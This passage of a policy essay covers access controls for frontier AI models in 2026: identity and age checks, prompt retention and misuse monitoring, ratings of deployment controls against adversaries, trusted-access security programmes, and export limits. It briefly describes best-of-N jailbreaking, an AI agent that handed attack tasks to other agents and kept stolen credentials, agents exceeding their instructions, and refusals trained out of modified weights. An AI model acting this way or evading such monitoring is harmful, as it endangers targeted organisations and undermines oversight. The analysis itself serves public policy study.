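A Claude user needs an account. Anthropic doesn't check everyone's identity, but in April 2026 it began asking some consumers for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* loosely describes when it may ask, listing access to "certain capabilities", routine integrity checks, and other safety or compliance measures. The ID must be physical, legible and current. Anthropic refuses scans, mobile driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs. The images go to a contractor, Persona, which keeps them on its own systems. Anthropic's staff can open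 the records there, for example to review an appeal, and the company will disclose them in response to valid legal process.

An age check leaves much less data behind. Claude is for adults only, and Anthropic disables an account when it detects signs that the user is a minor. The user can then prove their age through another contractor, Yoti, with a selfie, a document or an app. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that Yoti deletes the images after the check and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. This design is hard to apply to identity checks, because somebody has to keep enough information to recognise a banned user who comes back under a new name.

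When the programmer sends her request, automated classifiers screen it in real time, and the service may refuse to answer. But a request to find flaws is hard to judge on its own, because a thief could word it the same way. Anthropic therefore stores the prompt and the answer for at least 30 days, and automated systems search the stored data for suspicious patterns. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, employees can read a conversation only if the systems have flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations, using software that prevents copying and logs every access.

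If the reviewers find misuse, Anthropic can slow the account down, suspend it or close it. The programmer can appeal through a form that goes to the Safeguards team, which also enforces the rules.

If a customer buys access through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored data stays in that company's environment and may be kept longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the study of chip-level controls, reports that Google keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 60 days for designated advanced models, including Fable, and for 90 days for other models. OpenAI's default is 30 days.

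### The 30-day rule for Fable 5

Before June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers had "zero data retention", meaning the company did not keep their prompts and answers. When Fable 5 came out on June 9, Anthropic required 30 days of storage on every platform that offered the model. The rule affected only organisations that had zero retention, and Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations.

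Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A system that checks each request and keeps no record of it can't detect the repetition. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real attack spread out in this way, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic does not seem to have published a count of the attacks it caught only because it had kept the data, which would be the best evidence for the rule.

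Within a day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable while its lawyers studied the new terms, according to a report in The Verge that Reuters relayed on June 10. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic could keep flagged inputs for up to two years, and that Microsoft was offering the same model to its own business customers at the time.

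Firms with legal duties of confidentiality had the most trouble. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) mentions rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A bank that lets a new supplier store its data must notify its customers and update contracts. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the main objection was to an outsider reviewing the material. These firms already had staff with the training and clearance to review it.

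A firm could limit the harm by dividing its work. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains how a customer can accept storage in one part of its account and keep zero retention elsewhere. A law firm could then use Fable on its billing software and an older model on its clients' files. But it would be using the weaker model for its most sensitive work, which might benefit most from a better one.

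Competition probably helped persuade Anthropic to drop its data retention requirement. In August, OpenAI began testing a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pushback from business customers.

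Under the new system, which entered public beta in November, the customer stores the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud provider's in some deployments, analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any warning to the customer's security staff. The warnings don't include prompts or answers, and Pogorelec reports that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfer.

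Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that a compulsory copy would still exist. That is true, and a court or a hacker could reach it. But a bank that already stores millions of confidential records may not mind storing one more set, encrypted with its own keys.

The change in who receives the warning seems more important. Warning the customer works well when the customer is the victim, for instance because someone has stolen an employee's password or an AI agent has gone beyond its instructions, but if the customer is the attacker, the warning reveals that the activity has been detected. OpenAI's signal goes to OpenAI, which suits that case better. Anthropic still screens all requests in real time, so an attacker would still face some checks.

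Anthropic has also let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until the new system is ready, though it reserves the right in *Covered Models* to withdraw this option. Some customers may therefore use the model without the storage that the company called necessary in June, which suggests that the rule was more negotiable than it first looked. Large firms are attractive targets for thieves, and stolen business credentials were among Anthropic's own reasons for monitoring, so the exception carries some risk even if Anthropic may reasonably think that a well-known bank is unlikely to attack anybody.

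The customers who negotiated were mostly very large. More than 100 took part in the design, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Help Net Security calls them a self-selected group of large buyers. A two-person law practice owes its clients the same duty as these companies do, but it probably has no security team to read warnings or account manager to call. If the practice uses an ordinary consumer plan, Anthropic stores its conversations anyway.

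### Checks at OpenAI and in law

OpenAI announced identity checks for developers in April 2025. As Singh reported for the *Business Standard*, an organisation that wanted the most advanced models would need a government ID from a supported country. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that not all organisations would qualify. The 90-day limit makes it harder for a banned developer to start again immediately, but it may also delay an honest consultant who sets up accounts for several clients.

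Since September 1, 2026, users of OpenAI's most advanced cybersecurity models have also had to log in with a physical security key, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. A passport check shows who opened an account, and a key makes it more likely that the same person is still using it. The key protects against stolen passwords without revealing anything more about the user.

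Laws requiring age checks have mostly targeted harmful content, regardless of how capable the model is. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that show pornography to use highly effective age checks, and the regulator, Ofcom, has said this includes AI tools that can generate it. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 extend age checks to companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material. California's lighter approach, as passed in 2025, requires phone and computer operating systems to ask for the user's age at set-up and pass an age bracket to apps from January 2027, with no document needed.

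These laws allow age checks that reveal little about the user. Ofcom, for example, accepts facial age estimation, so a service can keep children out without learning an adult's name. A company that demands a passport to check age is therefore often asking for more than the law requires.

### Which adversaries the controls can stop

Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms that apply when someone uses a model, rather than when a developer trains it. Six monitor use (for example, by linking each request to an account), seven verify that the records are true, and seven enforce limits, such as filters, rate limits and shutdowns. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already runs the technology commercially. Requiring them by law would therefore largely standardise what companies do now. But the rating covers only the technology, so a provider that publishes its own test results counts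 as having the mechanism for reporting evaluations, even though nobody outside can verify them.

Ansari then rated each mechanism against opponents with low, medium and high capability in four roles: the developer of a model, the deployer who runs it as a service, the user, and the person who modifies it. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a highly capable one. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself; three gave partial protection and seventeen failed.

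Nearly every mechanism relies on the operator to keep honest logs and apply the filters, and a hostile state that operates the model would do neither. People who modify a model's weights can also train away its refusals, although a company that hosts the modified model can still apply controls outside it.

The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater repeated the readiness ratings for seven mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. The totals also count all mechanisms equally, though one good filter may stop more harm than several kinds of record. Still, the direction is plausible. Identity checks and logs inconvenience honest users but work best against amateurs, since a capable attacker can borrow an identity, spread requests over many accounts or run a model elsewhere.

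### People who lose access or privacy

An identity check excludes anyone without an acceptable document. The World Bank has estimated that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, though many of them are children, who could not use Claude anyway. Anthropic also refuses temporary papers, which could exclude some refugees and people waiting for a replacement card.

Some people with valid documents fail as well. In *Requesting Staff Assistance* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes losing access to advanced models after the system misread the language of a document and allowed no further attempt. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user describes passing the document check but being refused without a reason. In August, OpenAI apologised for its own error, which disrupted access to Daybreak, a restricted programme, and told some users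 to apply again with no guarantee of getting back in. These cases don't show how often checks go wrong, but the companies could easily publish failure rates.

A record that links a passport to a list of questions can endanger a dissident. A company that handles this record carefully may still have to surrender it. In May 2025 an American court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, an obligation that lasted until September. The order did not affect business customers whose chats OpenAI did not retain. Hackers could also steal the record. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

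Journalists face a similar problem in protecting their sources. A reporter who pastes a leaked document into a chatbot gives a copy to the operator. If the document concerns weapons or hacking, an automated system may flag it, and a reviewer outside the newsroom may read it. The reporter can't know in advance whether this will happen, and may do the work without the model.

Nobody knows how many people make that choice. No published study seems to have measured how identity checks or prompt storage affect the use of AI models, and Microsoft's restriction on its staff is the clearest reported case. Research on other services gives some indication. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, though reading the articles was legal. David Lang and colleagues found that in American states that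 required age checks on pornography sites, searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for its main non-compliant rival rose by nearly as much. If AI users behave similarly, strict checks will push some of them towards services that keep fewer records and have weaker safeguards.

### Does monitoring allow wider release?

The best reply to these objections is that fewer people would have access to the strongest models without monitoring. This reply supports real-time screening more than it supports keeping everyone's prompts, because Anthropic says it released Fable more widely than Mythos mainly because of Fable's extra safeguards, and describes the 30-day storage as a conservative addition.

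More generally, Goemans and colleagues point out that people improve models after release in ways the developer can't foresee. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If tests before release can't reveal everything a model will do, a developer that can detect misuse afterwards has better grounds for a wide release than one that can't.

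Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a scheme based on this idea, with stricter conditions of access as the risk rises. National AI safety institutes and an international standards body would define the tiers, which developers now decide for themselves.

| | AI for Learning | AI for Exploration | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Deliberately limited | Substantial, below the frontier | At or near the frontier |
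| Users | Anyone, anonymously | Registered users, with checks that tighten as capability rises | Vetted organisations |
| Records | None required | Identity and use | Identity, full logs and origin of the system |
| Weights | Open | Open or restricted | Not public |

A system's tier is the highest it receives on any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. A fairly weak model could therefore land in the top tier because it works for long periods with authority over outside actions. Many ordinary coding agents might fit that description.

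Toh and Jain also express the trade-off mathematically. Expected risk depends on capability, autonomy, field of use and the strength of control, which includes identity checks, logs and the power to cut users off. The regulator permits the widest access that keeps expected risk within a chosen limit. Stronger control lowers risk and so allows wider access, which is the simplest argument for monitoring. But control also weakens as access widens, because more users are harder to control, and it weakens most when anyone can download the weights. Whether better logs allow much wider access depends on the size of these effects, which the paper's curves illustrate but do not measure.

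The scheme would restrict access to the most capable models more than current practice does. Any commercial customer or consumer can now use Fable 5.2 under Anthropic's standard terms. Toh and Jain would reserve frontier models for vetted organisations, so an individual who showed a passport and accepted full logging would still get only the middle tier. They concede that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands.

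The bottom tier is more attractive, especially for the people identity checks hurt most. A journalist could run an open-weight model on a laptop and examine a leaked document without giving any company a copy. A refugee could use one without a passport. Both can already do this with open-weight models, so the tier would mainly add an assurance that regulators will leave such models alone. Its value depends on how capable the tier allows those models to be, and Toh and Jain give no figure for this. If regulators set a capability limit now and never raised it, anonymous users would fall further behind every year.

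## Early access for selected organisations

Under trusted access, a developer chooses certain users in advance and gives them a model earlier than everyone else, or with fewer safeguards. This differs from a staged release, in which everyone gets the model but has to wait, and from structured access, in which everyone can use the model immediately but only through a service the developer supervises. Most disputes about trusted access concern who decides which users qualify and on what grounds.

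OpenAI combined a staged release with trusted access for GPT-2 in 2019 because it worried about disinformation. Jack Clark, then its policy director, expected the technology to be mature enough for propaganda within a year or two. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. According to RUSI, OpenAI gave a few research groups larger versions early, under what it called "partnership-based model sharing". By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters.

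OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and from 2020 offered it as a hosted service. Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper "Structured access" argued for this approach, which lets developers control what people do with a model and stop them from copying it or removing its safeguards. Developers now generally offer closed frontier models to the public this way. But when a defender and a thief word a request in the same way, the developer can only refuse both, serve both, or find out who is asking. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the two main programmes of 2026, are attempts at the third option.

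### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners. They were three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Participants were to use the model for defence, such as searching their own code for flaws or staging attacks on their own systems.

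Anthropic said it chose the partners for their importance, because attackers can reach so much of the world through the partners' software. It published no criteria that other organisations could have used to judge whether they qualified.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200 after eight weeks. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*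 (2026). In August Anthropic made the abilities of Mythos 5 available to more defenders through partner security companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

On October 6, Anthropic greatly widened access by letting security professionals apply for one of three tiers. The details below come from its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

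| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised break-in tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
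| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also background checks and a record of security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |
| Target time | Two days | Two weeks, now longer because of demand | None |

These rules are far clearer than the selection in April. But existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic picked before it had published any criteria, moved into the top tier without a new review for current models. A power company that applies today must qualify under the new rules, and running critical infrastructure isn't enough by itself.

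The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists reasons Anthropic might turn an organisation down, including work outside defence, an identity Anthropic can't confirm, local laws that could force the organisation to hand over its access, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or police. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides that application too.

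### Daybreak

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as a more open rival to Glasswing, though still a gated one. In August the company divided it into two tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue get OpenAI's general models without the filters that screen ordinary customers' cybersecurity requests. Members of Daybreak Red can also use models that OpenAI trained specially for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. Applicants go through an identity check, promise in writing to do only authorised work, and accept monitoring.

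Access tiers can differ widely, and a "trusted" tier can add almost nothing for the hardest tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often each model carries out advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% for ordinary customers and 2.0% for members of Daybreak Blue, because the model itself still refused even without the outer filters. A large gap is to be expected, since OpenAI designed the test around tasks of this kind, and Blue members probably notice more difference in everyday work such as investigating a break-in.

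In August, OpenAI did not say how many members Daybreak had, so outsiders cannot compare its reach with Glasswing's. A separate partner programme lets security companies build OpenAI's models into the products they sell. Firms fill in an interest form, and OpenAI contacts those whose workflows it considers "a good fit", which gives a rejected firm little indication of what to change.

### The White House list

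Executive Order 14409 allows officials to help choose the "trusted partners" who receive a powerful model before the public does. In *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, the policy analyst Neil Chilson warned that officials could use gaps in the order to favour some organisations over others. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology praised the decision to keep the framework voluntary but also had concerns about the trusted partners.

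The limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 was an early trial of such a list. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI had mentioned only sharing the names. Sharing names differs from asking for approval, but the difference is smaller when the official who receives the list can also delay the launch. OpenAI said at the time that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

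When the export controls on Mythos ended, Anthropic continued Glasswing with the administration, and the Commerce Department kept the power to pull back access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

On July 17 CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the government was now deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. That week the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which officials and companies would find and fix software flaws together. One of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of approving who received the models. A White House official denied this and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases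 rest entirely with the companies".

CNBC cited one person who said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner. A day later Constantin (2026) went further in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, stating that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists already needed it. The companies' later rules are consistent with a narrower requirement. Anthropic names the US government as a reviewer only for Specialized Access, and two days would be very quick for officials to vet every Defense applicant. In its August announcement, OpenAI tells defenders to apply to the company and mentions no official approval. The administration may have scaled back its plan, or it may be concentrating on models that are not yet on sale.

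By September companies badly wanted to be on the government's list but didn't know how to get on it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the August framework was still unpublished, so applicants had no public criteria to meet. This is worse than a vague company programme in one practical respect, because a firm that the White House leaves off a common list could lose early access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, whereas a security firm that Anthropic turns down can still go to OpenAI.

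### What the programmes fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. In November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The other figures here come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), except the remainder, which is calculated by subtraction.

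| Status in the ledger, early November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Remainder, probably not yet reported | 193 |
| All published findings | 7,349 |

Anthropic had another 30,617 findings that it had not published. The fixes amount to 0.6% of all 37,966 findings, or about 4% of the flaws that maintainers had heard about and that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. The second figure is fairer to Anthropic, because nobody can fix a flaw before learning of it, but it is still low after seven months. Between September and November, the total rose by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15.

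The ledger may miss some repairs. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes there, while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. The ledger also contains very little about the organisations that Anthropic selected. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a security flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the repair does not appear in the ledger.

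The only accounts of those private repairs come from the companies. Anthropic said that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It also reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are good signs, since patches are what protect people. But the count of severe flaws may be too high if partners relied on the model's own ratings. Among findings in the open-source ledger with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3%.

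VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, concludes that Glasswing has overwhelmed maintainers. The ledger supports a more limited conclusion, which Anthropic had reached by June. Finding flaws has become easy, and checking and repairing them now takes most of the time. This is a reason to give early access to large software makers, because they own the code and employ people who can change it. It also means that giving more organisations access will not by itself produce many more repairs.

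### Hospitals, utilities and volunteers

There is no public count of how many small hospitals or local utilities took part in Glasswing, but the selection worked against them because an attack on a 50-bed hospital will not affect 100 million people. Anthropic expected such places to benefit indirectly, through the companies whose software they use. This makes some sense, since a small hospital usually can't see or repair the source code of its patient-record system, so the system's maker can do more with Mythos. But the hospital benefits only once it installs the update, and small organisations are often slow to do that.

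Since October, local utilities have been able to apply directly for Defense Access. The programme covers operators of critical infrastructure and requires much less evidence than the higher tiers. But it is still for people who regularly do security work, and a water company with a dozen employees may have nobody who does that work.

Anthropic and OpenAI reached volunteer maintainers more directly. By May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos. It gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, and in August it added a $35 million fund of Claude credits for developers. OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help projects fix discovered flaws. More than 30 projects had joined by June, including Python and curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Individual maintainers can also apply for Defense Access.

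Most maintainers encountered Mythos through the bug reports it produced. The curl project rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had earlier checked five findings from Mythos and confirmed one as a vulnerability. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Someone has to read each report to find out whether it is wrong. Credits let volunteers use Claude for some of this checking, but don't pay them for their time.

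### Academic access

University researchers get access to frontier models through separate programmes that award free seats, credits or computing time. A recipient's employer can still prevent them from using the model. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined what these programmes tell applicants about getting permission to use the model after receiving an award. Lavinda calls the distance between award and permission the "authorization gap".

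Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected 15 programmes in September 2026 and kept the ten that met set conditions, such as public terms and an open or recurring application cycle. Six belonged to AI developers, three to universities or a consortium, and one to a public agency. Each programme's terms were coded in two separate AI-assisted passes. Each pass found only three hidden institutional requirements in total, contrary to the original hypothesis that the programmes would be full of them. Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply.

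The terms gave much less detail about what happened after an award. Six programmes did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it. In eight or nine, depending on the pass, the terms did not clearly establish that a winner could start the intended work without further action by the university. This last result is the most important but also one of the least reliable. It includes unclear cases as well as definite obstacles, and the two passes agreed on it only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

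In one case, Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace for a research team at an American university, where policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda contacted the department and proposed using only public or unrestricted information. The system issued a ticket, but nobody had given a substantive answer when the study ended 18 days later. Approval may have come the following week. In the meantime, the developer could count 25 seats as awarded even though the team did not have permission to use them as planned.

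Delays of this kind favour universities that already have a contract with the developer and an office that reviews AI tools. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups, but equal awards will not produce equal access if one university approves them in a day and another has no procedure for approving them. Lavinda suggests that programmes publish the share of awards that are used at least once and how long it takes for that first use to happen. Developers could do this easily, since they can already see which accounts are active.

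### Security and commercial advantage

Early access is worth money even when every recipient uses it honestly. Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, beat every earlier model on a range of coding tests. Many partners had used it for several weeks before Anthropic announced it, and the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, nine weeks after the announcement. Several partners sell security products or cloud services, so smaller competitors outside the programme had to manage with weaker tools. Developers also gain from giving free credits, which introduce large customers to a model before they pay full price for it. RUSI notes that a close relationship with the US government can help a developer win public contracts.

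Anthropic's current terms limit this advantage. Members of the Cyber Verification Program may use the models only on their own systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers, and it does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves. But a security firm can apply to offer a service in which its own staff use Claude and the client receives a finished report. The firm can then advertise its membership. The entry requirements for Red Team Access are not prohibitive. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify with two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and proof of recent work. The registration requirement excludes newly founded firms from this route.

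A security expert with no commercial interest would have picked many of the same large organisations for the Glasswing list, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who runs it, including small hospitals. Their presence on the list therefore does not show that Anthropic was rewarding its customers. The argument is weaker for recipients that mainly protect themselves. One partner bank used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which was good for the bank and its customer but would not justify withholding the model from other banks.

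The security case for a small list also weakens over time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. By July 17, according to CNBC, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. That makes a long period of exclusive access hard to justify, though it doesn't prove that attackers had an equivalent of Mythos by then, since general performance is not the same as skill at hacking. Both Anthropic and OpenAI widened their programmes in August. The executive order sets no end to the trusted partners' head start. As long as the White House list stays secret, outsiders can't check whether the companies on it have any important software to repair.

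## Limits on access by country and nationality

American export controls can deny a company access to advanced AI because of where it operates, who owns it or its staff's nationalities, even if its plans are harmless. The controls apply to AI chips, the remote use of chips in someone else's data centre, and the models themselves.

Chip controls are the oldest of these limits. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a requirement from November 2023 covers firms headquartered in Macau or in any country under an American arms embargo, including China, even when they order through subsidiaries elsewhere. The controls have loosened at times. In January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export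 Policy Shift*, the department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China, and began to consider each one separately. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to American users. Recipients must also screen their own customers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

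A developer can also use chips it doesn't own. BIS, the department's export control office, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese developers could therefore rent processors abroad that they couldn't buy. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

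Controls on models are newer and patchier. The government never enforced its only general rule on exporting model weights, and the order of June 12, 2026 was a letter to one company. Neither does much about already published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

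### Why nationality is hard to check

When a disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", it is treated as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This approach suits a factory or a laboratory. An engine maker, for example, sees its engineers' papers when it hires them, so it knows which of them are foreign and can keep a drawing from the two or three who aren't allowed to see it.

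A chatbot company may know a user's email address, payment card and network address, which gives a rough location but not a nationality. Under the June order, an American in Paris could lawfully have used Fable 5, but a French student in Boston could not. Passports alone would not show who was allowed access, because export law ordinarily doesn't count permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons.

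Nationality limits are even harder to apply to business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that such a limit also applies to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to the model. Suppose an insurer in Ohio builds its claims software on Claude. Anthropic sees one American business account, but the requests may come from a claims handler in Manila, a contractor in Columbus with an Indian passport, and a program that runs unattended overnight. If the software switches automatically to the newest model, the insurer could start exporting without deciding to.

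Anthropic could pass the duty on to its customers, but each would then have to sort its staff by nationality, which carries legal risks. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export checks discriminated against some non-citizen workers. Limits by location are much easier to run because the rough location given by a user's network address is usually enough, although users can disguise it.

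### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, in an attempt to sort all countries by how far it trusted them. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to any country.

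Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Canada and Australia, faced virtually no limits on chips. Countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get none. Most other countries had national caps. The basic cap was about 50,000 H100-class chips per country up to 2027, less than half of what a single frontier developer typically used in 2025. A country could raise its cap through an agreement with Washington, and a cloud company could get more chips by meeting strict security and reporting standards. The tiers divided the European Union's single market, since Germany and Spain were among the eighteen allies but Poland and Portugal were capped.

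The weights of closed models above the threshold could not go to embargoed countries. Outside the United States, only companies with headquarters in a first-tier country could store them, and only in data centres that met strict standards. A Brazilian cloud company could not have hosted such a model for Brazilian hospitals, though the hospitals could have used it over the internet. Open-weight models were exempt. Cloud companies that rented out chips for training were supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the resulting model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

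The rule also favoured American and allied territory. First-tier cloud companies with permission to build beyond the caps had to keep 75% of their AI computing power in first-tier countries. A middle-tier country could buy services from these companies much more easily than it could compete with them.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had warned that the caps would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. Nobody can check that prediction, because the department never enforced the caps.

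The formal repeal came only in November 2026, as part of a new rule that again sorts countries, but on a different basis. The table applies to a locally owned buyer that wants advanced American chips and has no large Chinese customers.

| Buyer in | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany or Britain | Virtually no limit | No licence needed |
| Poland or Portugal | National cap | No licence needed |
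| Malaysia or Brazil | National cap | Licence needed |
| Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates | National cap | Licence needed |
| China | Ban | Licence needed; case-by-case review for some chips |

Poland is clearly better off. Malaysia's position is less certain, because a licence requirement without a published cap could allow it more or fewer chips than the old rule. Its companies have no fixed number to plan around and must depend on officials' judgement.

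### The remote-access rule

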